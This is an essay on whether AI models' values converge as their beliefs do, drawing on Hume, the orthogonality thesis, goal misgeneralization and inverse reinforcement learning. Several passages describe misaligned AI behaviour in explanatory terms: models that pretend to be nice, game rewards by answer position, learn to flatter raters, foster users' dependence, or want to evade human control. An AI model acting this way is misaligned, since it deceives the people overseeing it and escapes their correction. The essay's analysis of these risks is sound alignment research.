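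Even so, the motivational thesis doesn't rule out values converging. The thesis is that beliefs don't produce desires on their own, which leaves open where desires come from. Hume himself thought that moral feelings were close to universal, and he attributed this to the human constitution. He held that no nation, and no single person in any nation, had ever been entirely without them, and that only disease or madness could destroy them. On his account, then, minds can share values without reason being the cause, as long as something else gives them similar feelings. For models, that might be the text they learn from or the people who rate their answers.

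Hume's view is an obstacle to convergence only if whatever aligns models' beliefs leaves their desires free to differ. This premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The premise needs its own defence, because the motivational thesis does not entail it. For example, people's beliefs about snakes may not cause their fear of them, but nearly everyone who holds those beliefs is at least somewhat afraid.

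### The charge of a naturalistic fallacy

Many methods for giving AI systems values start from data about what people do or prefer. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that designers who rely on such methods often commit the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what is right from a description of how things are alone. They trace the mistake to the word "values", which can mean either what people in fact find desirable or ethical principles. Observation can reveal only the first. For example, "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical" is a bad argument, and more data about dishonest people would not improve it.

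Their clearest example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in the same way, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right did much better, but they point out that this was only because its designers picked well-behaved pedestrians. The same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

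A designer could make the inference valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people are observed to have. Kim and colleagues reject this premise, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Filtering out the bad examples doesn't justify the premise, because designers would have to use their own principles to decide which examples are bad. Asking experts doesn't help either. *Taking Principles Seriously*, a later paper by Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), cites research in which irrelevant factors swayed professional ethicists' intuitions as much as everyone else's.

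They propose that machines should learn only the facts from data and get their ethics from principles that people have justified independently. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) points out that one of their principles, which forbids plans that conflict with another person's, would make it wrong to take the last slice of brie at a party if another guest wanted it. This is a problem for their proposal, but it does not affect the charge of fallacy.

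The best-known exchange about the charge concerns Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that the average of many moral judgments is not inherently correct and often just reflects the majority view or the status quo. They wrote that morality isn't an empirical question like the weight of an ox, which can sensibly be estimated by averaging people's guesses. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes moral opinion, as the World Values Survey has done since 1981. Claiming that everyone should abide by the dominant opinion would take additional arguments, which they did not offer.

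That reply is correct but incomplete. Summarizing what people think is not a fallacy, and Kim and colleagues make this point about the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. They add that the people who build such systems will probably want more than a summary. In 2021 Kim and colleagues conceded that learning norms from experience does not automatically commit the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate what the system has learned. So the fallacy is treating the output as authoritative. Two models could learn the same summary of human preferences and come to act on it without anyone committing a fallacy.

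Delphi also provides slight evidence that models can learn the difference between "is" and "ought" as people use the words. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of sentences of the form "poor people have the right to own property", but with only 0.2% when "have" was changed to "should have". For identities related to social and economic status, the rate fell from 6.1% to 1.2%. Delphi apparently treated the first wording partly as a report on the world. The distinction is therefore present in the data, but learning it doesn't give Delphi access to what people really should have.

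Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the broader claim that, because of Hume's gap, no amount of behavioural data can settle which values lie behind the behaviour. Someone who picks option A over option B might be acting on a deep commitment or a whim, or might have misunderstood the options, and the recorded choice is the same in every case. But whether a choice was a whim is a fact about the chooser, and more data can help establish it, because people tend to drop their whims when acting on them requires a sacrifice and to keep their commitments. Behaviour may never fully reveal what people value, but that would be a gap between facts about behaviour and facts about psychology. Hume's gap separates all such facts from the question of whether a commitment is a good one.

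### The burning cat

Jiang and colleagues also considered, without taking a position, whether averages of moral judgments approach a moral truth, as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar approaches the real number. Averaging works for the marbles because people can see them, and what they see affects their guesses. For it to work the same way for moral judgments, moral facts would have to affect what people judge. The argument for convergent representations has a similar requirement, since it starts from events in the world that produce the data.

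Hume denied that we can observe moral facts in the world outside us. He wrote that someone who examines a wilful murder will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until he looks inward and finds a feeling of disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his day placed in the perceiver's mind. This comparison leaves room for convergence, because language models arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. Models can therefore learn a quality that depends on human perceivers, though what they learn is partly a fact about those perceivers.

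The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the modern version of the argument in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). In his example, you turn a corner and see some youths pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Similarly, a physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of the physicist's observation includes a proton. But Harman argued that we can explain yours by what the youths did and your moral upbringing, without supposing that the act really was wrong, because you would have had the same reaction whether or not it was.

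Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that people constantly use moral facts to explain things, often plausibly. For example, slavery was ancient, but widespread opposition to it arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A standard explanation is that slavery in parts of the Americas was much worse than earlier kinds. Sturgeon also argued that your reaction to the youths' treatment of the cat does depend on its wrongness. If the act is wrong because it is deliberate cruelty for fun, then for it not to be wrong, the youths would have had to be doing something else, and you would probably not have reacted as you did. Harman's test seems to work only if the wrongness could be absent while everything else stayed the same, and most philosophers on either side deny that it could.

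This doesn't prove that wrongness causes anything. If a car's shadow had not crossed the road, the car would not have crossed it either, but the shadow doesn't make the car move. Wrongness might likewise accompany cruelty without having any effect.

For a model that learns by prediction, the dispute comes down to whether wrongness is any use to the predictor. Let N be all the nonmoral facts about the scene and the onlooker, W the wrongness of the act, and D what the onlooker later writes about it. Harman's view implies that

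P(D | N, W) = P(D | N)

If a predictor already has N, adding W does not improve its predictions. It could predict every moral judgment in a library by representing only what people call wrong and why they call it wrong.

Sturgeon could accept the equation too. If wrongness consists in facts such as deliberate cruelty, then N already includes it, and adding it again changes nothing. Similarly, the temperature of a gas adds nothing to a full account of how its molecules move, yet thermometers still respond to it. Besides, no real model has anything close to all of N. It has a few sentences about a cat and has to predict the reaction from a compact summary of them. If "cruelty for fun" is the summary that predicts the reaction best, good predictors should come to represent it, and on Sturgeon's view they will then represent part of what makes the act wrong.

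But people have also called many things wrong that were not. A model that predicts the newspapers of 1900 well has to represent what their readers condemned, including interracial marriage. Representing those judgments lowers its error as much as representing sound ones, so low error doesn't show which judgments are sound. Sturgeon's reply allows moral facts to be among the causes of the data, but it provides no way to separate their influence from that of prejudice. Agreement between models trained on the same data doesn't provide one either.

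### Evolution as a common cause

Evolutionary debunking arguments add a more general reason for doubt. Dale and Saad (2024) introduce them in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true by luck, but you no longer have a justification for it. Debunkers argue that our values are in a similar position, because natural selection shaped them to a large extent and did so without regard to moral truth. Joyce traces our moral sense to an innate capacity that evolved because it helped people cooperate. The philosopher Sharon Street adds that there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

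Suppose a whole town had taken the pill. Models trained on the townspeople's letters would learn to predict the claim about baobabs, and better models would reproduce it more reliably. The models' agreement would be excellent evidence about the town but would tell us nothing about trees. If the debunkers are right, agreement between models on human values has the same limitation. Making the models more independent would not help much, because all the text comes from one species with one evolutionary history.

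Debunking arguments are very controversial. Dale and Saad report that some critics reject them because they would undermine too many other beliefs as well. A debunker can answer that accurate beliefs about cliffs and predators kept people alive, so selection favoured accuracy there, but this reply leaves less practical beliefs, such as philosophical ones, more open to debunking. Dale and Saad consider arguments against all of morality the least plausible kind. Other arguments target only particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial benevolence, and others have made similar cases against retribution and against the preference for our own species. If any of these succeeds, a model that learned human values perfectly would learn some that people ought to give up.

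Street draws a different conclusion from her own argument. She rejects moral facts that are independent of anyone's attitudes and defends constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the attitudes of actual moral judges. On that view, human text is the right sort of evidence because it records attitudes that help determine the moral facts. But if humans had evolved differently, they would have had different attitudes, and the moral facts would have been different too. Models trained on another species' writing might therefore converge just as firmly on other values, and neither group of models would be mistaken about the morality of the species it learned from.

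## Do the pressures that align models' beliefs also align their goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that models' beliefs can converge while their goals do not. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is really like, and that even a simple training process will push a system towards it. When a false belief leads to a wrong prediction, "reality hits back", and training corrects the belief. There is no such single answer for utility functions, because a great many of them are coherent. A system can do what its trainers want on every test case while having a goal that would lead it to act differently elsewhere, and nothing that happens in the world will show that the goal is wrong.

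Yudkowsky was writing about alignment, which means getting an AI system to want what its developers intend. This differs from convergence, since ten models could all have the same unintended goal. But if he is right about the asymmetry, the world pushes models towards the same beliefs without pushing them towards the same goals.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the company Goodfire AI, illustrates the asymmetry between beliefs and goals with two flaws in a model's training. In the first, the model has learned the false rule that logarithms almost always begin with the digit 2. If it relies on this rule to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and a capable model may trace the error and stop using the rule. In the second, the training data were meant to teach niceness, but the model has also come to value making people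 psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but only its other desires can move it to change. It might give up the desire for dependence, give up niceness, or blend the two into something new, and no failure like the one in the bridge simulation would show which choice was a mistake.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

Suppose two agents have read the same hospital records. Both conclude that treatment A cures a certain disease with probability 0.9 and treatment B with probability 0.2. The first agent has a utility function U, which gives a cure 1 and a failure 0. The second has −U, which gives a cure −1 and a failure 0. Their expected utilities are:

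- First agent: 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, so it chooses A.
- Second agent: −0.9 for A and −0.2 for B, so it chooses B.

A common measure of prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For treatment A, both agents' average error is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33, and no forecast can do better. An agent that thought A cured half of all patients would average 0.69, so training would move its estimate towards 0.9. This calculation doesn't include the agent's utility function, so data from a million more patients would give the second agent no reason to change what it wants.

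The example depends on both agents learning from the same records. If each learned only from the patients it had treated, it would see little of the treatment the other agent favored and could stay wrong about it. Different goals can therefore also keep beliefs from converging. Pretraining on text is closer to learning from shared records than to learning only from one's own patients.

The two agents would also want some of the same things. Suppose a test could reveal in advance which treatments would cure a particular patient, and that A and B work or fail independently of each other. With the test, the first agent can cure the patient unless both treatments would fail, which raises the probability of a cure from 0.9 to 0.92. The second can prevent a cure unless both would work, which lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.18. The test raises each agent's chance of success by 0.02, so they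 would value it equally.

This is a small case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to want the same means. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky gives doing scientific research and pretending to be nice for a while as examples of strategies that even an agent devoted to paperclips could find useful. So the structure of the world can make agents prefer the same means without giving them the same final goals. A researcher who asked the two hospital agents only about tests, budgets and accurate records might conclude that they had the same values.

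### What competence requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes half of the asymmetry by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where P is the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. It assumes that these probabilities never change, that every state can eventually lead to every other, and that the agent always sees which state it is in.

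A goal in this framework is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. The agent receives a goal along with the history so far and returns an action, without randomizing. It counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Anyone who can question such an agent can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

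|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. Two such agents can then differ in their estimates by at most 0.09, regardless of how their developers built or trained them.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. In the hospital, the agent might have to press one of two buttons. The left one commits it to the goal that at most k of the next 100 patients on treatment A recover, and the right one to the goal that more than k do. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome, so it should press right when k is 50 and left when k is 98. It will switch somewhere near 90, and the switching point reveals its estimate of the cure rate.

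This is a strong reason to expect capable agents' world models to agree, but it has limits. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without having learned these probabilities, so the pressure comes from longer tasks. Even a competent agent may know little about very rare events. The method does seem to work on agents that fail completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the team recovered the probabilities from such agents with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and that see only part of their surroundings, as long as δ is below one half.

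The theorem does not determine which goals an agent will have, because the goal is an input. To meet the theorem's condition, the hospital agent must be as competent when its goal is for few patients to recover as when its goal is for many to recover. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with two older ones. Planning derives a way of acting from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and a way of acting. Their own procedure derives the world model from the goal and the way of acting. Each procedure needs two of the three, so a world model alone determines neither what an agent wants nor what it will do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which takes the agent's utility function as given.

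### Possible goals and likely goals

The hospital agents are an instance of the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky argues for it by imagining that aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent could do the same reasoning simply because it wants paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be convoluted, inefficient or ignorant of its own nature, and that pursuing the goal is no harder for it than for someone paid to do so.

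The orthogonality thesis rests on a weaker assumption than Hume's gap. It requires only that an agent can answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, without first answering moral ones. Yudkowsky adds that the thesis is compatible with some moral claims being better justified than others, because an agent that pursues paperclips isn't trying to work out what is justified. The thesis does conflict with the view that anyone who understands what is right must be motivated to do it.

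If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular values. It doesn't follow that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, though people often read the thesis that way, partly because "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. Knowing which combinations are possible tells us very little about which are common. A baby born anywhere can learn any language, yet nearly everyone who grows up in Lisbon speaks Portuguese. In the same way, the models that companies actually train could nearly all have similar goals. The extension claim is about those models, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't refute it. Training could make their goals similar, and the pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed for representations are obvious candidates for how.

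### The three pressures applied to goals

Training on a wider range of tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them, but it does less to narrow down final goals. An agent that wants to cure patients and an agent that wants its developers to keep it running will both write good code and pass chemistry exams if training rewards this. More tasks of this kind make both agents more knowledgeable without favouring either goal. Tasks can distinguish between goals only if the goals lead to different behaviour. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests adding such tasks, including decisions about whether to evade human control or how to run the world if given the chance. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

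Ordinary tasks might still select for some goals indirectly. The essay from Goodfire AI describes a hypothetical model with human-like empathy that spends part of its effort wondering whether solving endless calculus problems is really the best thing it could be doing. Training would favour a model with some stranger goal that never distracts it. If several companies train on such problems, their models might all become single-minded. This would be a real convergence in dispositions, partly due to the demands of the tasks, but it would have little to do with learning what humans value.

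The second pressure is network size. Larger networks come closer to the best solution for their training objective. For prediction, that solution is the true probabilities, whoever does the training, but for reward it is whatever behavior earns the most, which depends on what the developer chooses to reward. If one hospital rewards its agent for cures and another for short stays, larger networks will make each agent better at its own task, and the two may act less alike as a result. Developers with the same intentions could also get the same unintended result. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so predicting their ratings as well as possible requires predicting the errors too. If raters everywhere favor flattery, capable models could all learn to flatter.

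Alignment researchers disagree about how a bias towards simplicity would affect goals. One argument is that systems' goals become simpler as the systems become more intelligent. It assumes that intelligence is largely compression, since a system that finds a pattern no longer has to store every detail. More intelligent systems would therefore have more compressed representations, including representations of their goals. The simplest goals, on this argument, are ones that a system can evaluate by adding up many tiny parts, for example by counting the copies of some molecular pattern in the universe. Goals would then converge in kind, though perhaps not on the same pattern, and people would find the outcome worthless.

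Critics object that the reasons for expecting compression apply to descriptive representations of the world, not to normative ones. A system with a better description will express its goal in new terms, but a faithful translation picks out the same outcomes and need not be simpler. Defenders reply that goals and beliefs aren't so distinct. In people, having a goal is often much like having a deep-rooted belief that something would be good, and people do try to simplify their moral views. Defenders therefore see no reason why a pressure towards simplicity should affect only beliefs. They add that the orthogonality thesis doesn't help the critics, because it concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely. If goals were uncorrelated with beliefs, a superintelligent system would be as likely as a human to have goals about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning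 things gave off.

The phlogiston example does establish some connection between beliefs and goals. Models can have goals only about things they can represent, so models with similar concepts will at least have similar goals available to them. It is much less clear whether intelligence simplifies goals. A dog's goals seem more complicated than those of a single-celled paramecium, and a person's more complicated than a dog's. Compression that distorts beliefs makes predictions worse, which limits how far the distortion can go, but distorting a goal lowers the model's reward only where the reward depends on the difference. Simplicity also doesn't favor either of the two hospital agents, because their utility functions differ by a minus sign.

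### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Rewards correct goals to some extent. A hospital that rewards cures will soon change an agent that acts on −U. But suppose a nurse marks the chart of each patient who recovers, and the marks are always right during training. An agent that wants cures and an agent that wants marks will then always earn the same reward. The reward cannot favour one over the other, even though the two would behave differently once they could mark the charts themselves.

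*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training in such an environment may lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues introduced the idea for agents that learn from rewards.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied goal misgeneralization in simulated mice that earned a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In some mazes, going to the corner or collecting a dish would also get the mouse the cheese, and in others it would not. Where the mice did badly at finding cheese in the second kind of maze, they tended to do well at reaching the corner or the dish, even though nobody had rewarded them for this. They could still find their way around, so poor navigation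 did not explain their failure. Something similar happens with language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct every time, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

Beliefs can go wrong in the same way, since a network that has only seen cows in fields may rely on the grass to recognize them. But when it fails to recognize a cow on a beach, it has made a false prediction, and more data will correct it. A mouse that has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese gets what it was after even when the corner is empty, and only a trainer who still rewards cheese can change that goal. Trainers can make such corrections only where people can check the behavior. *Alignment remains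 a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still directly review what current models do, and that the difficulty lies in situations where they no longer can. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that without substantial efforts to prevent it, future systems could learn goals that people would find very undesirable.

Yudkowsky's main example of misgeneralization is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than for descendants as such, and they later invented contraception. The essay from Goodfire AI adds that people try to correct abilities that misfire, for example by calming themselves when adrenaline interferes with a maths test, but feel no need to realign their desires with reproduction.

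The same example, though, is also evidence for convergence. People in every society have broadly similar desires because they have similar brains and a common ancestry, even though evolution was not selecting for those desires. The mice that missed the cheese also tended to miss it in the same way. Misgeneralization is a serious problem for developers who want a model to have a particular goal, but models with similar designs and training might well misgeneralize in similar ways.

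### Do values generalize further than abilities?

Yudkowsky concluded that once an AI system's capabilities start to generalize to very different situations, they will generalize further than its alignment. *A central AI alignment problem* treats this as one of the main technical obstacles that any alignment plan must address. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a conjecture in a paper on training with human feedback that the model that scores answers, called the reward model, usually generalizes better than the model that produces them.

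Millidge points out that a reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. This suggests that the large model's representations already contain most of what is needed to evaluate an answer. He also thinks that judging is generally easier than doing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it, and adults seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one. An AI system unsure about the value of an outcome can be cautious and assume it is bad, but there is no equally simple way to handle uncertainty about how to achieve something. And because people write about their values so much, a model learns about them with little extra training while learning about the world. He contrasts this with AI agents' trouble with long tasks, which was better evidence in 2024 than it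 is now.

Most of this supports the claim that capable models will understand human values, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's asymmetry. The hospital agent with −U can recognize a cure as easily as the agent with U, but it counts the cure as bad. If a single layer scores answers by kindness, reversing the signs of its weights produces a layer that scores them by unkindness, and the reversed layer is no harder to train. The comparison with proofs also assumes a fixed standard of correctness, but the dispute is about where an agent's standard comes from.

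Millidge's observation about reward models does count against another of Yudkowsky's claims, that intelligence has a relatively simple core and alignment doesn't. If human evaluations are a simple function of representations that capable models already share, developers may not have to change much to give different models similar values. Millidge still sees several problems. Somebody has to choose the values, he doesn't fully understand how to instil them in the parts of a system that act without planning, and a system that optimizes directly against a reward model may find the reward model's flaws.

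*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* defends a more modest optimism. Present systems may behave well because of a tangle of drives quite unlike human ones, and similar tangles could plausibly produce good behaviour in more powerful systems. Image models can make errors that people never would, but this doesn't show that they are too unreliable to use. On this view, models could come to behave alike even if their drives had little in common.

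### What developers reward

Developers' choices are a simpler reason to expect similar values. Hardly any company wants to sell a model that insults its users or helps them build bombs, and companies reward much the same conduct in post-training. Their methods are related too. A comment under *Broadening the training set for alignment* groups Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles, with OpenAI's deliberative alignment and probably Google DeepMind's approach. Similar rewards should produce similar dispositions, at least in the situations the rewards cover. This could bring models' values close together even if Yudkowsky is right that the world never corrects a goal.

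If models' goals converged because their developers wanted the same thing, the convergence would last only as long as the developers agreed, and its cause would differ from the one that supposedly makes models' descriptions converge. Suppose one company trained its model to believe, falsely, that treatment A cures only a fifth of patients. The model's forecasts would be wrong in hospital after hospital. If the company instead trained it to recommend treatment B because B is cheaper, the forecasts would stay just as accurate, and any pressure to change the model would have to come from patients, doctors and regulators.

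## Can human values be learned from data about human behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to have a model work out what people want from what they do, so that developers don't have to decide for themselves what to reward. If a record of people's behaviour determined their values, every capable learner would arrive at the same values, just as it would arrive at the same cure rate for a treatment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record doesn't determine people's values, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

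### One lunch, four explanations

Suppose that Ana tells her colleagues the salad is the best thing on the menu and then orders cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann use three functions to describe a person. A policy π gives the action that the person takes in each situation. A reward function R scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1 by how much the person values it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if p(R) = π.

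Ana's policy is to praise the salad when she is talking and to choose cake when she is ordering. At least three pairs produce it:

| Planner | Praise salad | Praise cake | Order salad | Order cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

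In the first row, Ana enjoys praising salad and enjoys eating cake. In the second, she wants nothing and acts out of habit. In the third, she hates doing both but does them because she always picks the worst option. Most people would give a fourth explanation, that she wants salad but gives in when she sees cake. Under this explanation, ordering salad has a reward of 1 and ordering cake a reward of 0, and her planner picks the higher reward unless cake is on display.

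Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore its reward. Watching Ana at more lunches would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume a learner that knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up.

The ambiguity matters when someone acts on the answer. Suppose an assistant orders lunch for Ana without knowing which reward function is hers. If it always brings salad, she may value cake at 1 and salad at −1, in which case she loses 2 points, the largest loss any choice could cause. Tossing a coin would limit the expected loss to 1. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work implies that no strategy can guarantee much better, because for every strategy there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

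They call their result an instance of the is-ought problem, with Ana's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought". But the gap is between behaviour and psychology, as it is in Spizzirri's similar claim. Ana's brain may hold evidence that her behaviour doesn't, but someone would still have to say which processes in it count as her values and which as obstacles to them.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

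Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, with one more line that applies the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any row of the table. For the indifferent planner, these lines set every reward to zero and tell the planner to ignore it. All three rows are therefore about as simple as an explanation of Ana can be. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which a single character stands for the right answer.)

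The explanation that people would find sensible is probably more complex, because it has to state when and how strongly cake tempts Ana, and do the same for all her other biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to capture such details accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple method for telling wants from mistakes.

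This is the weaker half of their argument, and they present it as a conjecture. Critics point out that because Ana's behaviour is very complex, the sensible explanation of it could also be very complex and still be the simplest one available. If her brain works by wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly, describing the wants and the imperfections may be the shortest way to describe what she does. The critics also think the argument proves too much, because someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that merely lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Defenders answer that rival physical theories can predict different results for experiments nobody has run, whereas the rival explanations of Ana make the same predictions about everything she would ever do, so no experiment on her behaviour could distinguish them.

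Even if the critics are right, it is hard to use simplicity to determine the sign of the reward. Suppose we reverse every reward in the sensible explanation, so that salad is worth −1 to Ana and cake 0, and give her a planner that reverses the signs back before it acts. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is only two minus signs longer. An assistant that adopted this version would bring her cake every day.

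If someone reliably acts to reduce a quantity, it seems right to treat that quantity as a cost to them and not a reward. But this is a rule about what counts as wanting something, and records of behaviour don't contain it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions. They hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer human values.

### Which ambiguities affect decisions?

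Even if the learner knows exactly how Ana's planner works, her reward function is still ambiguous. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how ambiguous a reward function is for several kinds of data. They count an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose.

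Doubling all the rewards, for example, makes no difference to which actions are best. Neither does potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the rate at which Ana discounts the future. In effect, she gets extra reward for walking into the café and loses it when she leaves. She can't gain from this by changing her route, so her best course of action stays the same.

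Mistakes can make behaviour more informative. If Ana always orders what she prefers, her orders show that she prefers cake to salad but not by how much. Many researchers assume instead that people choose better options more often, but not always, with odds of

P(cake)/P(salad) = exp(β × [R(cake) − R(salad)])

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If β is 10 and cake is worth 0.9 to her and salad 0.8, she orders cake about 73% of the time. If salad is worth only 0.6, she orders cake about 95% of the time. The frequencies therefore reveal the size of the difference, which an assistant needs when it has to weigh a risk.

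But this works only if her mistakes follow the formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what is good for them. If an observer assumes only that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can in general infer only their favourite action in each situation. If their mistakes follow the formula, the observer can put a limit on its error about their whole reward function.

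A change of surroundings is more dangerous. Suppose the cake in Ana's café is fresh nine times out of ten and stale otherwise. One reward function gives fresh cake 1 and stale cake 0, while another gives fresh cake 0 and stale cake 9. Ordering cake is worth 0.9 on average under both, so her orders in this café can't show which one is correct. In a second café, half of the cake is stale. Cake there is worth 0.5 under the first reward function, less than salad at 0.8, but 4.5 under the second.

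Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the remaining ambiguity in such cases has no effect on how the learner ranks courses of action, if people make mistakes in the way the learner assumes and the reward function is used in the environment where it was learned. But they also proved that if the consequences of actions change at all, the data allow reward functions that are as far apart in the new environment as two reward functions can be. This second result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, as they do with fresh and stale cake.

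Watching Ana in both cafés would solve this problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. Human text describes people in many different situations, so this kind of ambiguity may shrink as models learn from more of this text. More data wouldn't reduce the ambiguity in the table, though, because Ana could be anti-rational in every café.

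### What text adds to choices

Besides making choices, people say what they value, praise and blame one another, and argue about it. That evening, for example, Ana may write in her diary that she wishes she had ordered the salad.

Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that choices alone can be a poor guide to values. Wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain, so someone can crave a thing without enjoying it, and a drug addict may wish they did not want the drug. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they received the treats on the tray they did not point to. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five even though they understood the rule. A learner with access only to their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats. Almost any adult watching would see that this is wrong, and adults have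 written a great deal about wanting the wrong thing, which could give a learner evidence that choices alone do not provide.

Formally, though, speech and writing are behaviour too. The table already included Ana's praise of the salad, and the anti-rational planner explained it as easily as it explained the cake. To learn from her diary, a model has to assume that people mostly mean what they write, while allowing for politeness and boasting. Text doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it lets the model assume that people are usually sincere in their diaries, which is much more plausible than assuming that they always choose what is best for them.

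Another reply is that learners could make the same assumptions about error as people do. The theorem applies to people too, yet they often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. A language model might learn these assumptions from the explanations people give. Many people who hear about Ana's lunch will mention willpower, and hardly any will suggest that she hates cake and always does what she hates.

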